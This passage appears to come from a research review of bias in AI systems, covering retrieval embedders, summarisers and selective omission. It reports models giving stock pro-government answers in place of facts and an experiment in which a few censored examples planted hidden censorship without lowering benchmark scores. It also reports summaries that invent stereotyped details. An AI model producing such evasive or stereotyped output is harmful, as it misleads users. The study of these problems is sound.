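| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.5 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

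For Llama 8B, about half of the system's slant came from the documents. A neutral embedder would have moved the score from −0.50 to −0.24, which is the slant the model contributes when the retrieved documents are balanced. With Llama 405B, nearly all of the slant came from the documents, although that model on its own was almost as liberal as Llama 8B. Among the four models with a strong lean, those that followed the documents more closely kept less of their own lean.

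This also explains why the best embedder is usually biased in the opposite direction. Setting *R* to zero in the formula gives

*E* = −(*L* + ε)/*s*.

A neutral embedder is therefore ideal only if *L* + ε is zero. Llama 8B still leans liberal with balanced documents, so it needs an embedder that leans conservative. The lower the sensitivity, the stronger the embedder's opposite lean has to be, and that lean can't exceed 1. Qwen 2 7B had such a strong liberal lean and such low sensitivity that no embedder could bring the system to zero on politics.

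Kim and colleagues report that an embedder of 109 million parameters could overcome the bias of a model with 405 billion, because the embedder determines what the larger model reads. They suggest that larger models are more sensitive to the embedder's bias because they follow instructions better, and the instruction here was to answer from the context. On politics, a nearly neutral embedder (0.04) was enough to overcome the 405-billion-parameter model's bias.

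The results for gender were different. The same model's implied sensitivity was about 1.1, so it followed the documents closely, but a neutral embedder would still have left a bias of −0.36 towards naming men. Builders can't assume that a model that follows its documents on one topic has no remaining slant on another.

Retraining the embedder took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but it made the search results less relevant. On a standard measure of whether the top result is relevant, the original embedder scored 0.526 and the one that balanced Llama 8B on politics scored 0.481. Balancing on gender barely lowered the score. Choosing at random among the top few results instead did not reduce the bias, because most of the top eight documents leaned the same way.

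### Several documents at once

Most RAG applications give the model more than one document. For that case, Zhao and colleagues extended the formula with a separate weight for each position in the prompt:

*R* = *w*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*E*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*E*ₖ + *L* + ε.

Here *E*₁ is the average bias of the documents in first place, *E*₂ of those in second place, and so on. The researchers estimate *L* and ε together as one constant, which means they don't have to explain the large offset. The formula assumes that each document's effect doesn't depend on what the others contain. This is unlikely to be exactly true, for example when the second article rebuts the first.

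The researchers set the slant of each document position directly instead of retraining an embedder. They kept liberal and conservative documents in separate collections and drew from each with a chosen probability. A position filled by a conservative document with probability *m* has an expected bias of 2*m* − 1. They tried many combinations of slants with two, three and five documents on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, for both politics and gender, which made 24 settings. For each setting, they fitted the weights on four fifths of the combinations and predicted the rest.

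By Zhao and colleagues' count, the linear model predicted the bias of unseen combinations in 17 of the 24 settings. On politics, it explained 90% to 99% of the variation for all four language models. Its worst result was 40%, for Gemma on gender with five documents. Llama gave most weight to the first documents, while Qwen spread its weight more evenly on politics. Some positions in the five-document gender tests had negative weights, so putting a woman's biography there made the system more likely to choose a man. They suggest redundant or conflicting documents as a possible cause.

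Their algorithm, FARO, uses these weights to choose documents. It takes the 20 most relevant candidates for each question and adjusts each one's relevance score according to its slant and the weight of its position. This penalises documents that would increase the system's bias and rewards those that would reduce it. FARO finds the best arrangement for every question at each of 81 penalty sizes and keeps the most relevant result whose predicted bias is between −0.1 and 0.1.

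When the researchers ran the chosen documents through the models, the measured bias fell within that range in 17 of the 24 settings. Mistral's political score went from −0.36 to 0.04 with three documents. Qwen's overshot with two, going from −0.38 to 0.14. FARO failed on politics for Gemma at every number of documents tested. With two, Gemma's score barely changed, from −0.145 to −0.155.

Gemma often refused to choose an answer. A refusal adds zero to the bias score because it favours neither side, so a system that refused every question would appear perfectly balanced. Zhao and colleagues warn against reading this as fairness and report refusal rates next to the scores. Without documents, Gemma refused 89% of the 200 political questions and scored −0.10, which means that about 21 of its 22 answers were liberal and one was conservative. With one document, it refused 15.5% and scored −0.165.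 Among the questions it answered, the bias fell from about −0.9 without documents to −0.2 with one, even though the overall score moved further from zero.

### When a model overrides its documents

In these tests the documents could pull the model towards one of two acceptable opinions. Related research examines what happens when a document contradicts a fact the model learned in training. Jeripity Venkata tested this on five models with 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Each prompt included a false sentence like "The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter." He used Wikipedia page views to separate well-known subjects from obscure ones.

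Given only the false sentence and the question, the models nearly always repeated the false answer, except Llama 4 Maverick, which did so for 72% of well-known subjects. In another condition, the model answered first and then received the false sentence as a new source. Four of the five models now resisted much more often when the subject was well known. A third condition used a sample of 100 questions and a prompt that told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

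| Share of answers that followed the false sentence | After answering first, obscure subjects | After answering first, well-known subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 43% | 71% |

When the prompt told the models to answer only from the document, all five followed its false sentence every time. The builder's instruction had a larger effect than the choice of model or the fame of the subject. A chatbot that answers from memory first and searches only when the user objects is closer to the second condition, so more of what the model learned in training will remain in its answers.

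In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found instructions less reliable than Jeripity Venkata did. They used whole passages, some deliberately implausible, such as one attributing the grooves on a moon of Mars to a dance party. GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate at reporting the content of an implausible passage than of one that matched its own knowledge, although the prompt told it to rely on the passage alone. It also did not reliably follow the opposite instruction. When it was told to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that matched that knowledge, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. Jeripity Venkata used single sentences, which were probably easier to follow or ignore on command than a realistic article would be.

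No fixed rule about whether to trust the model or the documents can be right every time. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes answers that faithfully repeated a forum joke and a satirical article, although the model had learned the correct information in training. The answers did not mention the conflict, so they were poorly calibrated as well as inaccurate. A rule that favoured the model's memory would fail when the document is right and the model is out of date. The study found that a disagreement between the two does not show which one is wrong.

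Earlier studies that Jeripity Venkata reviews found that when passages contradict each other, models favor the one that matches what they learned in training. Political slant rarely involves such a clear contradiction, since two articles with opposing slants on a library closure can both be accurate. If models treat opinions the same way, the model has more influence on the answer when the documents are balanced than when they are one-sided, because a balanced set always contains support for the model's own lean. In a longer answer, the model must also choose which facts to keep from each side. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) isolates this choice by supplying one article from each political position.

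### Can one bias safely offset another?

An embedder that leans conservative to balance a liberal model is correctly tuned only for that model. Suppose a builder tunes the embedder to 0.40 for Llama 8B and later upgrades to Llama 405B. By the estimates above, the system's score would go from zero to about 0.36, a clear conservative slant that neither the new model nor the corpus has. If a provider updates a rented model without much notice, the builder may not know that the embedder is now adding slant instead of removing it.

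The correction is somewhat more robust to changes in the corpus. Kim and colleagues varied the balance of a small corpus and found that the best embedder remained best when the balance changed only slightly. A heavily retrained embedder behaved less predictably. Zhao and colleagues applied their fitted weights to a second set of political questions, and the bias stayed below that of ordinary retrieval. But both sets came from the same collection of paired political statements, so this was a fairly easy test.

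Real questions vary more. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), replacing one side's terms with the other's reversed which side open-weight models supported in 16.9% of matched comparisons. Models also moved towards the political identity stated in a user's biography. *L* is therefore not constant, and Tang and colleagues showed that *E* also shifts towards the asker. An offset that is right for neutrally worded questions may be too weak for a liberal user and too strong for a conservative one. Rewriting every question before the search might help, but *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) found that no rewriting method fixed every retrieval bias tested, and that the effects varied considerably between retrievers.

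Answers can also be one-sided even when their average slant is zero. FARO balances slant across the whole set of questions, so it could leave every answer about wages liberal and every answer about guns conservative. It makes changes where they reduce relevance least, which may not be on the questions where the model is most slanted.

The measurements are coarse. Both studies divide politics into two sides and gender into two groups, and they force the model to choose one answer when a good assistant might explain both. The political labels are also uncertain. When Kim and colleagues asked people to label documents as left, centre or right, two people agreed 64% of the time, and the model used as a judge agreed with people 60% of the time. *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis* (Salari, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) tested written answers about COVID-19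 treatments and found that they moved towards the ideology of the retrieved articles. But it measured this by textual similarity, which rises whenever an answer reuses an article's words. All three studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and FARO's were all small. Today's models may well follow documents more closely, as Llama 405B did, but their sensitivities may differ.

For some questions, balance is the wrong goal. Zhao and colleagues chose questions with two equally acceptable answers and state that equal treatment is not a general requirement. If a reader asks whether a drug works, retrieving slanted documents to offset the model's slant could push the answer away from the evidence. The offset also creates a problem of openness when an application shows its sources. Its answers might be balanced on average, but a reader who followed the links would get a selection that the builder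 had deliberately slanted. With a backbone like Llama 405B, a builder could avoid most of this on political questions by retrieving a balanced set of documents, which alone would bring the bias close to zero.

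## Do summaries take on the model's way of framing events?

A summariser usually works from a single text that the user or builder has already chosen, so giving several models the same text and instruction is a simple swap test. Researchers have run such comparisons on news articles, product reviews, interviews and invented messages.

### An accurate summary with a slant

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives two summaries of a BBC article about a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in burgers and sausages on sale in South Africa. The human-written summary gave those facts and attributed them to the study. A language model wrote that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal" over "meat products that contain animals". Pastorino and Moosavi consider both summaries compatible with the facts.

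The model's sentence could easily pass a check for factual errors, although "growing" is arguably a factual claim that the article would have to support. The word "scandal" influences how readers judge the event. The sentence also leaves out which animals were involved, even though that was the news. It doesn't mention the study either, so readers can't tell what the claim is based on.

### How often models frame the news

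Pastorino and Moosavi built a benchmark, FIFO, to measure how often this happens. It uses XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries written by people. FIFO contains 15,499 summaries by 27 systems, from small models such as BART and T5 to GPT-4, Claude and Llama. They count selective omission as framing, along with slanted wording and attributions of blame.

A jury of three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo) decided by majority vote whether each summary contained framing. To check the jury, an expert in framing analysis labelled 320 randomly chosen summaries and settled the doubtful ones with a second expert. Agreement between the jury and the experts was 0.616 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the jury had flagged and in 16.3% of those it had not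 flagged.

Pastorino and Moosavi used these two percentages as weights to calculate a calibrated framing rate:

FR = (0.778 × number flagged + 0.163 × number not flagged) / total.

If the jury flags 60 of a system's 100 summaries, the rate is (60 × 0.778 + 40 × 0.163) / 100, or 53.2%.

The formula narrows the differences between systems, probably too much. A system with no flagged summaries scores 16.3%, one with only flagged summaries scores 77.8%, and a gap of 10 points in the jury's labels becomes a gap of about 6. On average, 77.8% of flagged summaries are really framed, but the share will be higher for a system that frames often and lower for one that seldom does. So if the jury judges all systems equally well, the true differences between them are larger than the published ones.

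The jury may not judge all the summaries equally well, however. It consists entirely of GPT models, and it may rate the summaries that GPT models wrote as more neutral than a person would. One pair of weights for all systems can't correct for a bias that affects only some of them, and the 320 expert labels, about 12 for each of the 27 systems, are too few to estimate a separate error rate for each system. The experts also labelled only model-written summaries, so the jury's error rate on human-written ones is unknown.

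With those reservations, people used framing in 31% of their summaries about health and science, the lowest rate of six topics, and in about 53% of those about politics, the highest. The larger models often exceeded the human rate, including nearly all of them in politics and many in health and science. Part of the excess in health and science could be overstated conclusions, which are also a calibration problem.

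Smaller models often framed less than people. Pastorino and Moosavi warn against treating this as a strength, because a poor summary may be too muddled to convey any interpretation. Within families such as T5 and BART, however, the larger versions tended to frame slightly less (a correlation of −0.44), so they suspect that training matters more than the number of parameters. Length may play a small part. Framed texts averaged 147 words and unframed texts 83, but the correlation between length and framing was only 0.19.

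Fine-tuning on XSum's human-written summaries lowered models' framing rates, with a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of 7.8% to 19.3%. BART's nationality errors also varied with the builder's choice of training method and data. A summariser fine-tuned on plain BBC sentences may therefore show much less of the underlying model's framing than one that is only prompted.

FIFO has other limits as evidence of inheritance. Its 27 systems come from two earlier collections that used different BBC articles, so only systems within the same collection summarised the same texts. The framing rate also doesn't show which side a summary favours. Two models could each frame half of their political summaries, one in favour of the government and the other against it, and get the same score. Finally, the most recent systems belong to the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, and the models that builders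 rent today may have quite different rates.

### Changes in tone and emphasis

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) compared each summary with its source instead of with a human summary. The study used 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini labelled every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted how often a summary's label differed from its source's.

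They also measured whether a summary favoured the start of the text. They cut each source into thirds and used an embedding model to score the summary's similarity to each third. They counted a summary as favouring the start if it scored more than 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle third.

On average, summaries changed the tone in 26.42% of cases and favoured the start of the source text in 10.12%, but the rates varied widely between models. The figures for the first four models come from an earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, and the researchers added Qwen and Gemma in their replies to peer reviewers.

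| Model | Tone changed, reviews | Tone changed, interviews | Start favoured, reviews | Start favoured, interviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

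Phi-3 changed the tone of reviews more than twice as often as Llama 3 8B did, mostly because it turned 21.2% of all reviews from positive to neutral, compared with 6.7% for Llama. A shopping site that summarised reviews with Phi-3 would make buyers seem less positive about its products than they were. With interviews, GPT-3.5 moved 11.2% from negative to neutral and 8.6% from neutral to negative. These changes partly cancelled out, so a developer who looked only at the average tone would have missed most of them.

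Some of the changes are probably labelling errors. When Alessa and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's labels against the star ratings of 500 reviews, 92% were right. If it mislabelled 8% of the reviews and, independently, 8% of the summaries, the labels would disagree in up to 15% of cases even if every summary kept the review's tone. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a mixed review tends to produce a mixed summary, so the real figure should be lower. Still, labelling errors could account for a good deal of Llama's 14.5%. The 20-point gap between Llama and Phi-3 is much harder to explain this way, since GPT-4o-mini labelled both.

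One of the study's examples shows how hard the labelling is. A reviewer praises a Samsung tablet's apps and custom home pages, complains about its storage, battery and speakers, and ends by returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary of it negative, so the study counted a change of framing. But the summary mentions the praise, the main complaints and the return, and a negative label also suits the review, since the reviewer returned the tablet.

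The scores for favouring the start need even more caution. Qwen and Gemma scored far higher than the other models, but Llama 3 8B's score on reviews rose from 7.0% to 22.9%, close to Gemma's, when the researchers told it to avoid framing bias and not to omit the middle. Either the measure is very sensitive to the instruction or something else in the set-up changed between runs. In both cases, the table doesn't establish that Gemma favours openings more than Llama does.

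One peer reviewer raised a more basic problem, objecting that the study did not compare the models with human summarisers and that a slight change of tone can be reasonable editorial judgement. Alessa and colleagues replied that a summary of a review should keep its writer's opinion, and that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The area chair, who oversaw the reviews, accepted the point about opinion but not the one about interviews, because summarising would be pointless if every part mattered equally. The chair is right about interviews, and the argument is even stronger for news, where reporters usually put the most important facts first. But for a review like the tablet one, which opens with praise and ends with a return, a summary that favoured the start would be seriously misleading.

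To find out whether such changes affect decisions, the researchers asked 70 people to read either original product reviews or models' summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The researchers deliberately chose extreme examples, in which the model had made a neutral or negative review sound positive. Among the four models with an available breakdown, only about 4% of review summaries changed in that direction. A change of tone can therefore strongly influence a reader, but most review summaries would have a much smaller effect.

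### Changing only who the text is about

It is hard to tell a summariser's slant from the source's in summaries of ordinary articles. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, found that 74% of the gendered words in XSum's articles were male. They then tested simple programs on another collection, from CNN and the Daily Mail, measuring how far the summaries were from mentioning men and women equally. A program that picked three sentences at random scored 0.15, while one they had designed to be sexist scored 0.02 and so looked much fairer.

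To test summarization models for gender bias, Steen and Markert took 683 news articles and made 20 versions of each by changing first names, pronouns and titles. BART, PEGASUS and three Llama 2 chat models were about as likely to mention a person with a man's name as one with a woman's. Gender bias appeared mostly in details that the models invented. In one case, BART wrote that Melissa Levin was her company's first female executive, which the article did not say.

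AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates AI systems, applied the same idea to the on-device model that Apple opened to developers in 2025, and published the results in *On-Device Foundational Biases* in February 2026. For the first test, the researchers wrote 200 fictitious news stories and made four versions of each that differed only in the main character's stated ethnicity. The model summarised every version ten times, which gave 8,000 summaries. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the summaries mentioned the ethnicity of 53% of white characters, 64% of Black ones, 86% of Hispanic ones and 89% of Asian ones.

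Each of those summaries could be accurate. The slant is visible only across many of them, when a white man regularly becomes "a man" and a Hispanic man remains "a Hispanic man". AI Forensics interprets this as the model treating being white as the default. That explains only part of the pattern, because the summaries' rate of mentioning ethnicity for Black characters is closer to the rate for white characters than to the rates for the other two groups. In a separate test with 200 real BBC headlines, summaries kept women's first names 80% of the time and men's 69%, and they more often referred to men by surname alone.

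The second main test used more than 70,000 short scenarios with two people in different occupations and a pronoun that could refer to either. A faithful summary would keep that ambiguity. Apple's model attached the pronoun to one of the two people in 77% of cases, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes, so about 52% of all summaries added a stereotyped reading and 25% added the opposite one. The model's choices closely followed the share of women in each US occupation, as Llama 3 8B's choices had on WinoBias.

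A third test used 900 ambiguous scenarios to cover eight other characteristics, including religion, disability and sexual orientation. In one scenario, the text mentioned two clients, one of them gay, and left unclear which one had tested positive. The summary attributed the result to the gay client. Apple's model made an unsupported link like this in 15% of cases, and 72% of those links matched a stereotype.

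AI Forensics repeated this test with Gemma3-1B, a Google model about a third the size of Apple's. Gemma invented a link in 6% of cases, and 59% of those links matched a stereotype. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives stereotyped links in about 11% of scenarios for Apple and 3.5% for Gemma. The difference in how often the models invented a link, 15% for Apple and 6% for Gemma, is more reliable than the difference in how often those links matched a stereotype. If Gemma summarised each scenario once, its 59% comes from only about 54 summaries, too few to distinguish from an even split between stereotyped and other links.

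### Objections to the Apple audit

AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial, gender biases if the query is vague* called the ambiguous pronouns the biggest flaw in the research, because real messages may not contain them. AI Forensics acknowledges that it constructed the scenarios to probe for bias and that real notifications may be worded differently. That is a good reason not to expect stereotyped pronouns in half of all real summaries. But the ambiguous wording doesn't explain why Gemma did better on the same kind of artificial text, and the objection doesn't apply to the ethnicity test, which contained nothing ambiguous. The stories in that test were unusual in another way, though, since news reports seldom mention that someone is white.

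For its audit, AI Forensics reached the model through its own application, using the same Foundation Models framework as outside developers. Apple's notification summaries may behave differently, because Apple fine-tunes its models for that task. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile* describes adapters for summarisation and other tasks in the 2025 model. The results are therefore better evidence about other companies' applications than about Apple's notification summaries, although much of the coverage focused on Apple's summaries.

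Neither The Decoder nor AppleInsider reported a response from Apple. When Apple announced the next generation of models in June 2026, it repeated its aim "to avoid perpetuating stereotypes and systemic biases" and reported significant progress on responsible AI in general, but gave no figures for stereotyping. It is unknown whether the replacement model still makes these errors.

### When a difference between models counts as inheritance

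The Apple audit's comparison with Gemma was a swap test on a very simple application, a model with a short prompt. It found an inherited distortion, since replacing Apple's model with Gemma would have removed about three fifths of the invented links. The remaining 6% might come from a habit the two models share, which a swap test can't reveal, or from how the researchers wrote the scenarios.

Differences in framing are harder to interpret than differences in invented links, because there may be no correct answer to compare them with. If one backbone opens the library story with the fall in visits and another with the petition, the choice of model has clearly affected the framing, but an editor still has to decide which opening is fairer. FIFO's human summaries help by showing how often journalists frame the same material, though they reflect the habits of a single broadcaster.

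The results from Alessa and colleagues also show that a gap between two models can depend on the prompt. With the ordinary instruction, Phi-3 changed the tone of 34.5% of reviews and Llama 3.2 3B of 14.9%. With the instruction to avoid framing bias, Phi-3's rate fell to 25.5% and Llama 3.2 3B's rose to 24.0%. Llama 3 8B stayed at about 15% under both instructions. A builder who chose Llama 3.2 3B over Phi-3 for its lower published rate, and then added an instruction to avoid framing bias, could have lost almost all of the advantage. Builders can use published differences between models to decide which habits to look for, but they have to measure the size of the effect with their own application's prompt.

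## What gets left out because of the model?

A model can leave information out in two ways. *Selection* is keeping some of the available facts and dropping others. *Avoidance* is refusing a subject or giving a reply that doesn't address the question. Every short answer involves selection, but avoidance tends to depend on the subject and can affect every answer about it.

### Choosing from three accounts of one story

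To study selection, researchers can give a model more facts than it has room for and record which ones it keeps. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* does this with PoliFrameQA, a benchmark of 1,907 questions about US political news. Each question comes with three short articles on the same story, from a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning outlet. The researchers kept only questions that a model could answer from any one of the articles alone, so it never has to rely on one side because the other articles lack the information.

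The researchers had GPT-4o-mini answer each question from one article at a time, then split these reference answers into *atomic facts*, statements that each make one checkable claim. Of the roughly 71,400 facts, about 47,000 also appeared in an answer based on another outlet. Software sorted the rest into 19,200 neutral facts and 5,200 biased ones. A fact counted as biased if including it could sway a reader's view of the story. Human annotators unanimously called "Netanyahu is 70 years old" neutral and "Rod Blagojevich undermined democracy" biased.

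Many facts are hard to classify. Agreement between one annotator and the majority of four others had a kappa of only about 0.35, and agreement between the software and the human majority had a kappa of 0.45. Lowering the software's cut-off from 0.30 to 0.25 would have made the biased group a third larger. The absolute amounts of bias are therefore less reliable than the comparisons between models.

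The model under test receives all three articles and writes one answer, which the researchers also split into facts. Let *A* be the facts in that answer, *N* the distinct neutral facts in the reference answers (including all the shared ones), *B* the biased facts, and *B*ₖ the biased facts from the outlet with leaning *k*. |*A*| is the number of facts in *A*, and *A* ∩ *N* is the set of facts in both *A* and *N*.

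Coverage = |*N* ∩ *A*| / |*N*|

BiasRatio = |*B* ∩ *A*| / |*A*|

SBiasₖ = |*B*ₖ ∩ *A*| / |*B*ₖ|

Coverage is the share of the neutral facts that the answer includes. BiasRatio is the share of the answer that consists of biased facts. SBias, or selective bias, is the share of one outlet's biased facts that appear in the answer.

Suppose three articles on the library closure yield 20 neutral facts and five biased ones, two from the left, one from the centre and two from the right. A model writes an answer with 15 of these facts. Twelve are neutral, one is a biased fact from the left and two are biased facts from the right. Coverage is 12/20, or 60%, and BiasRatio is 3/15, or 20%. Selective bias is 50% for the left, 0% for the centre and 100% for the right.

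Four small open models included between 47.6% and 56.5% of the neutral facts, so each left out around half. GPT-4o-mini included more, but it had written the reference answers. Some loss was unavoidable because the three articles total about 260 words and the answers are roughly 100 words long.

All four models repeated a larger share of the right-leaning outlets' biased facts than of the centre outlets', by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. The researchers call this selective amplification, but the evidence for a partisan tilt is weak. For every model, the 95% confidence interval on the gap between right and centre includes zero. Llama 2's runs from −1.3 to 7.5 points. The gap between left and centre, for which the study gives no interval, ranged from −1.3 to 4.1 points. An article supplies fewer than one biased fact on average, so a few questions can change these figures substantially. When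 the researchers generated new answers with different random seeds, the gap between right and centre changed sign for two of the three models they tried. They also always gave the articles in the same order, with the right-leaning one last, so a model that favoured the last article would appear to favour the right.

### Passed on by the model or chosen by it?

PoliFrameQA counts a fact as biased only if it matches a biased fact from one of the articles. Its measures can show whether a model picks biased facts more readily than neutral ones, but they miss any slant the model adds, as in the summary that called the findings about meat a "scandal".

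If each shared fact is counted once, the four models' answers contained no more bias than a random selection of the available facts would. Biased facts made up 7.6% to 10.9% of the facts in the models' answers, against roughly 11% to 13% in the reference answers. Counting a shared fact once for every outlet that reported it lowers the reference figure to about 7%, which would suggest mild amplification, but an answer normally states a shared fact only once.

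Llama 2 included 48% of the neutral facts (Coverage) and 55% to 60% of each side's biased ones (selective bias). DeepSeek 7B included 55% of the neutral facts and 52% to 57% of each side's biased ones. This comparison also suggests that these older models mostly passed on their sources' slant without strengthening or weakening it.

Newer models show more sign of a choice. The researchers ran eight models from the Qwen and Llama families on 500 of the questions, and seven of them appear here:

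| Model | Neutral facts included | Biased share of answer | Left's biased facts included | Centre's | Right's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.0% | 10.0% | 59.8% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.7% | 11.5% | 46.3% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 37.3% | 9.0% | 54.3% | 65.6% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 35.0% | 10.0% | 50.8% | 65.1% | 63.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.7% | 7.9% | 51.2% | 51.7% | 57.9% |
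| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9% | 11.8% | 41.1% | 47.4% | 45.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.9% | 12.0% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 53.9% |

Qwen2 7B kept neutral and biased facts at fairly similar rates. Qwen3 32B kept 35% of the neutral facts but more than half of the biased ones from every side. Some of this difference may come from how it was measured. The researchers suggest that newer models paraphrase more, and software may detect a striking claim in a paraphrase more easily than a routine detail.

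Larger models did not select facts more evenly. Going from 7 or 8 billion parameters to about ten times as many raised all six selective-bias figures across the two model families, by 3.1 to 12.5 points, while Coverage changed by 2 points or less. Each selective-bias figure has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, so the fact that all six rose is better evidence than any single rise. No political side consistently gained, and in several of the newer models the biased facts most likely to be kept came from the centre.

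### Training a model to repeat less bias

The researchers also tried to reduce the bias in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B. Two methods changed only the prompt. One added a short request for neutrality, and the other defined left, centre and right reporting and asked for balance. The others, DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model, trained the models on pairs of answers graded by how many biased facts they repeated.

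DPO had by far the largest effect. It lowered the share of biased statements (BiasRatio) from 7.9% to 2.6% for Llama and from 10.0% to 2.4% for Qwen. It also lowered Coverage by 21.9 points for Llama and 33.4 points for Qwen, so both models left out almost four fifths of the neutral facts. A builder who tracked only BiasRatio would have considered DPO a success and missed these omissions.

The prompts brought BiasRatio down to about 7% for both models. They lowered Coverage by one point for Llama and by 9 to 11 points for Qwen. Reinforcement learning, which the researchers applied only to Llama, lowered Coverage by 4 points and resulted in a BiasRatio of 6.4%.

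Selective bias hardly improved under any method. After DPO, Qwen still included 64% to 69% of each side's biased facts, slightly more than before. This is hard to reconcile with its BiasRatio, which fell to a quarter of its earlier value. The set of biased facts is fixed, so a shorter answer that includes just as many of them should have a higher BiasRatio. The figures would fit if the trained model gave empty or nearly empty answers to many questions and those answers were counted in some averages but not others. Whatever the explanation, Coverage fell enough to show that the training removed much more than slant.

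### Refusals and stock answers

Researchers have studied avoidance mostly in Chinese models, because censorship records show in advance which subjects are sensitive. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and to keep out content that harms the nation's image. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. No other model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The difference was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which counts against the idea that Chinese models are simply more cautious or less capable. The study is observational, so it can't establish that the rules caused the refusals.

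Some answers avoided the subject without being refusals. One model's answer to a question about internet censorship in China was that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. It did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers contained none of the key facts, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models.

Pan and Xu reached the models through APIs, where a provider can add its own filters. To avoid such filters, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, examined the version of DeepSeek-R1 that anyone can download and run. They gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o on topics that China censors. They removed any that one of three American models flagged as harmful, then kept the 10,030 that R1 censored.

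R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on these questions it skipped that step. It gave a stock statement favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and openly refused in only 2.7%, so counting only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan has always been part of China.

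The researchers chose questions that R1 censored, so the set can't show how often R1 avoids Chinese politics in general. To measure that, they wrote 30 new questions in each of 96 categories. R1 censored every question in 66 of the categories.

### Do models derived from R1 avoid the same subjects?

Builders often use a derivative of a well-known model instead of the original. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops* that by March 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. DeepSeek made six smaller models by *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. It trained versions of Qwen and Llama on about 800,000 examples to reason like R1.

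The six distilled models refused or gave a stock answer to only 0.15% to 0.30% of the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, did so for 13.4%. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a similar case, in which one of DeepSeek's models answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps and a model distilled from it answered that there was.

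The distillation examples probably contained very little Chinese politics. To test the effect of including more, Naseh and colleagues added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mixture. With 30 censored answers in the mixture, the model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%). With only ten, it censored 82%, or 98.5% if the ten were open refusals. The censorship also spread to other sensitive Chinese topics. Scores on maths and science tests stayed close to those of a model trained without the censored answers, so ordinary performance checks would not have revealed the change.

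The low rates for DeepSeek's distilled models come from questions in English. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked one of these models, the 7-billion-parameter version built on Qwen, 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Human reviewers found Chinese Communist Party framing in 78% of its answers and classed none as a refusal. Qwen2.5-7B used such framing in 94% of its answers, so the distilled model may have inherited the habit from Qwen rather than R1. A builder who tested only in English could easily miss this framing.

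### Running the model locally

More recent studies also find avoidance in open-weight models, though not in all of them. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in the country named. Chinese models refused more often when a request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place, and the gap appeared among open-weight models too. The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than with expressing an opinion, even when the proposed gathering supported the government.

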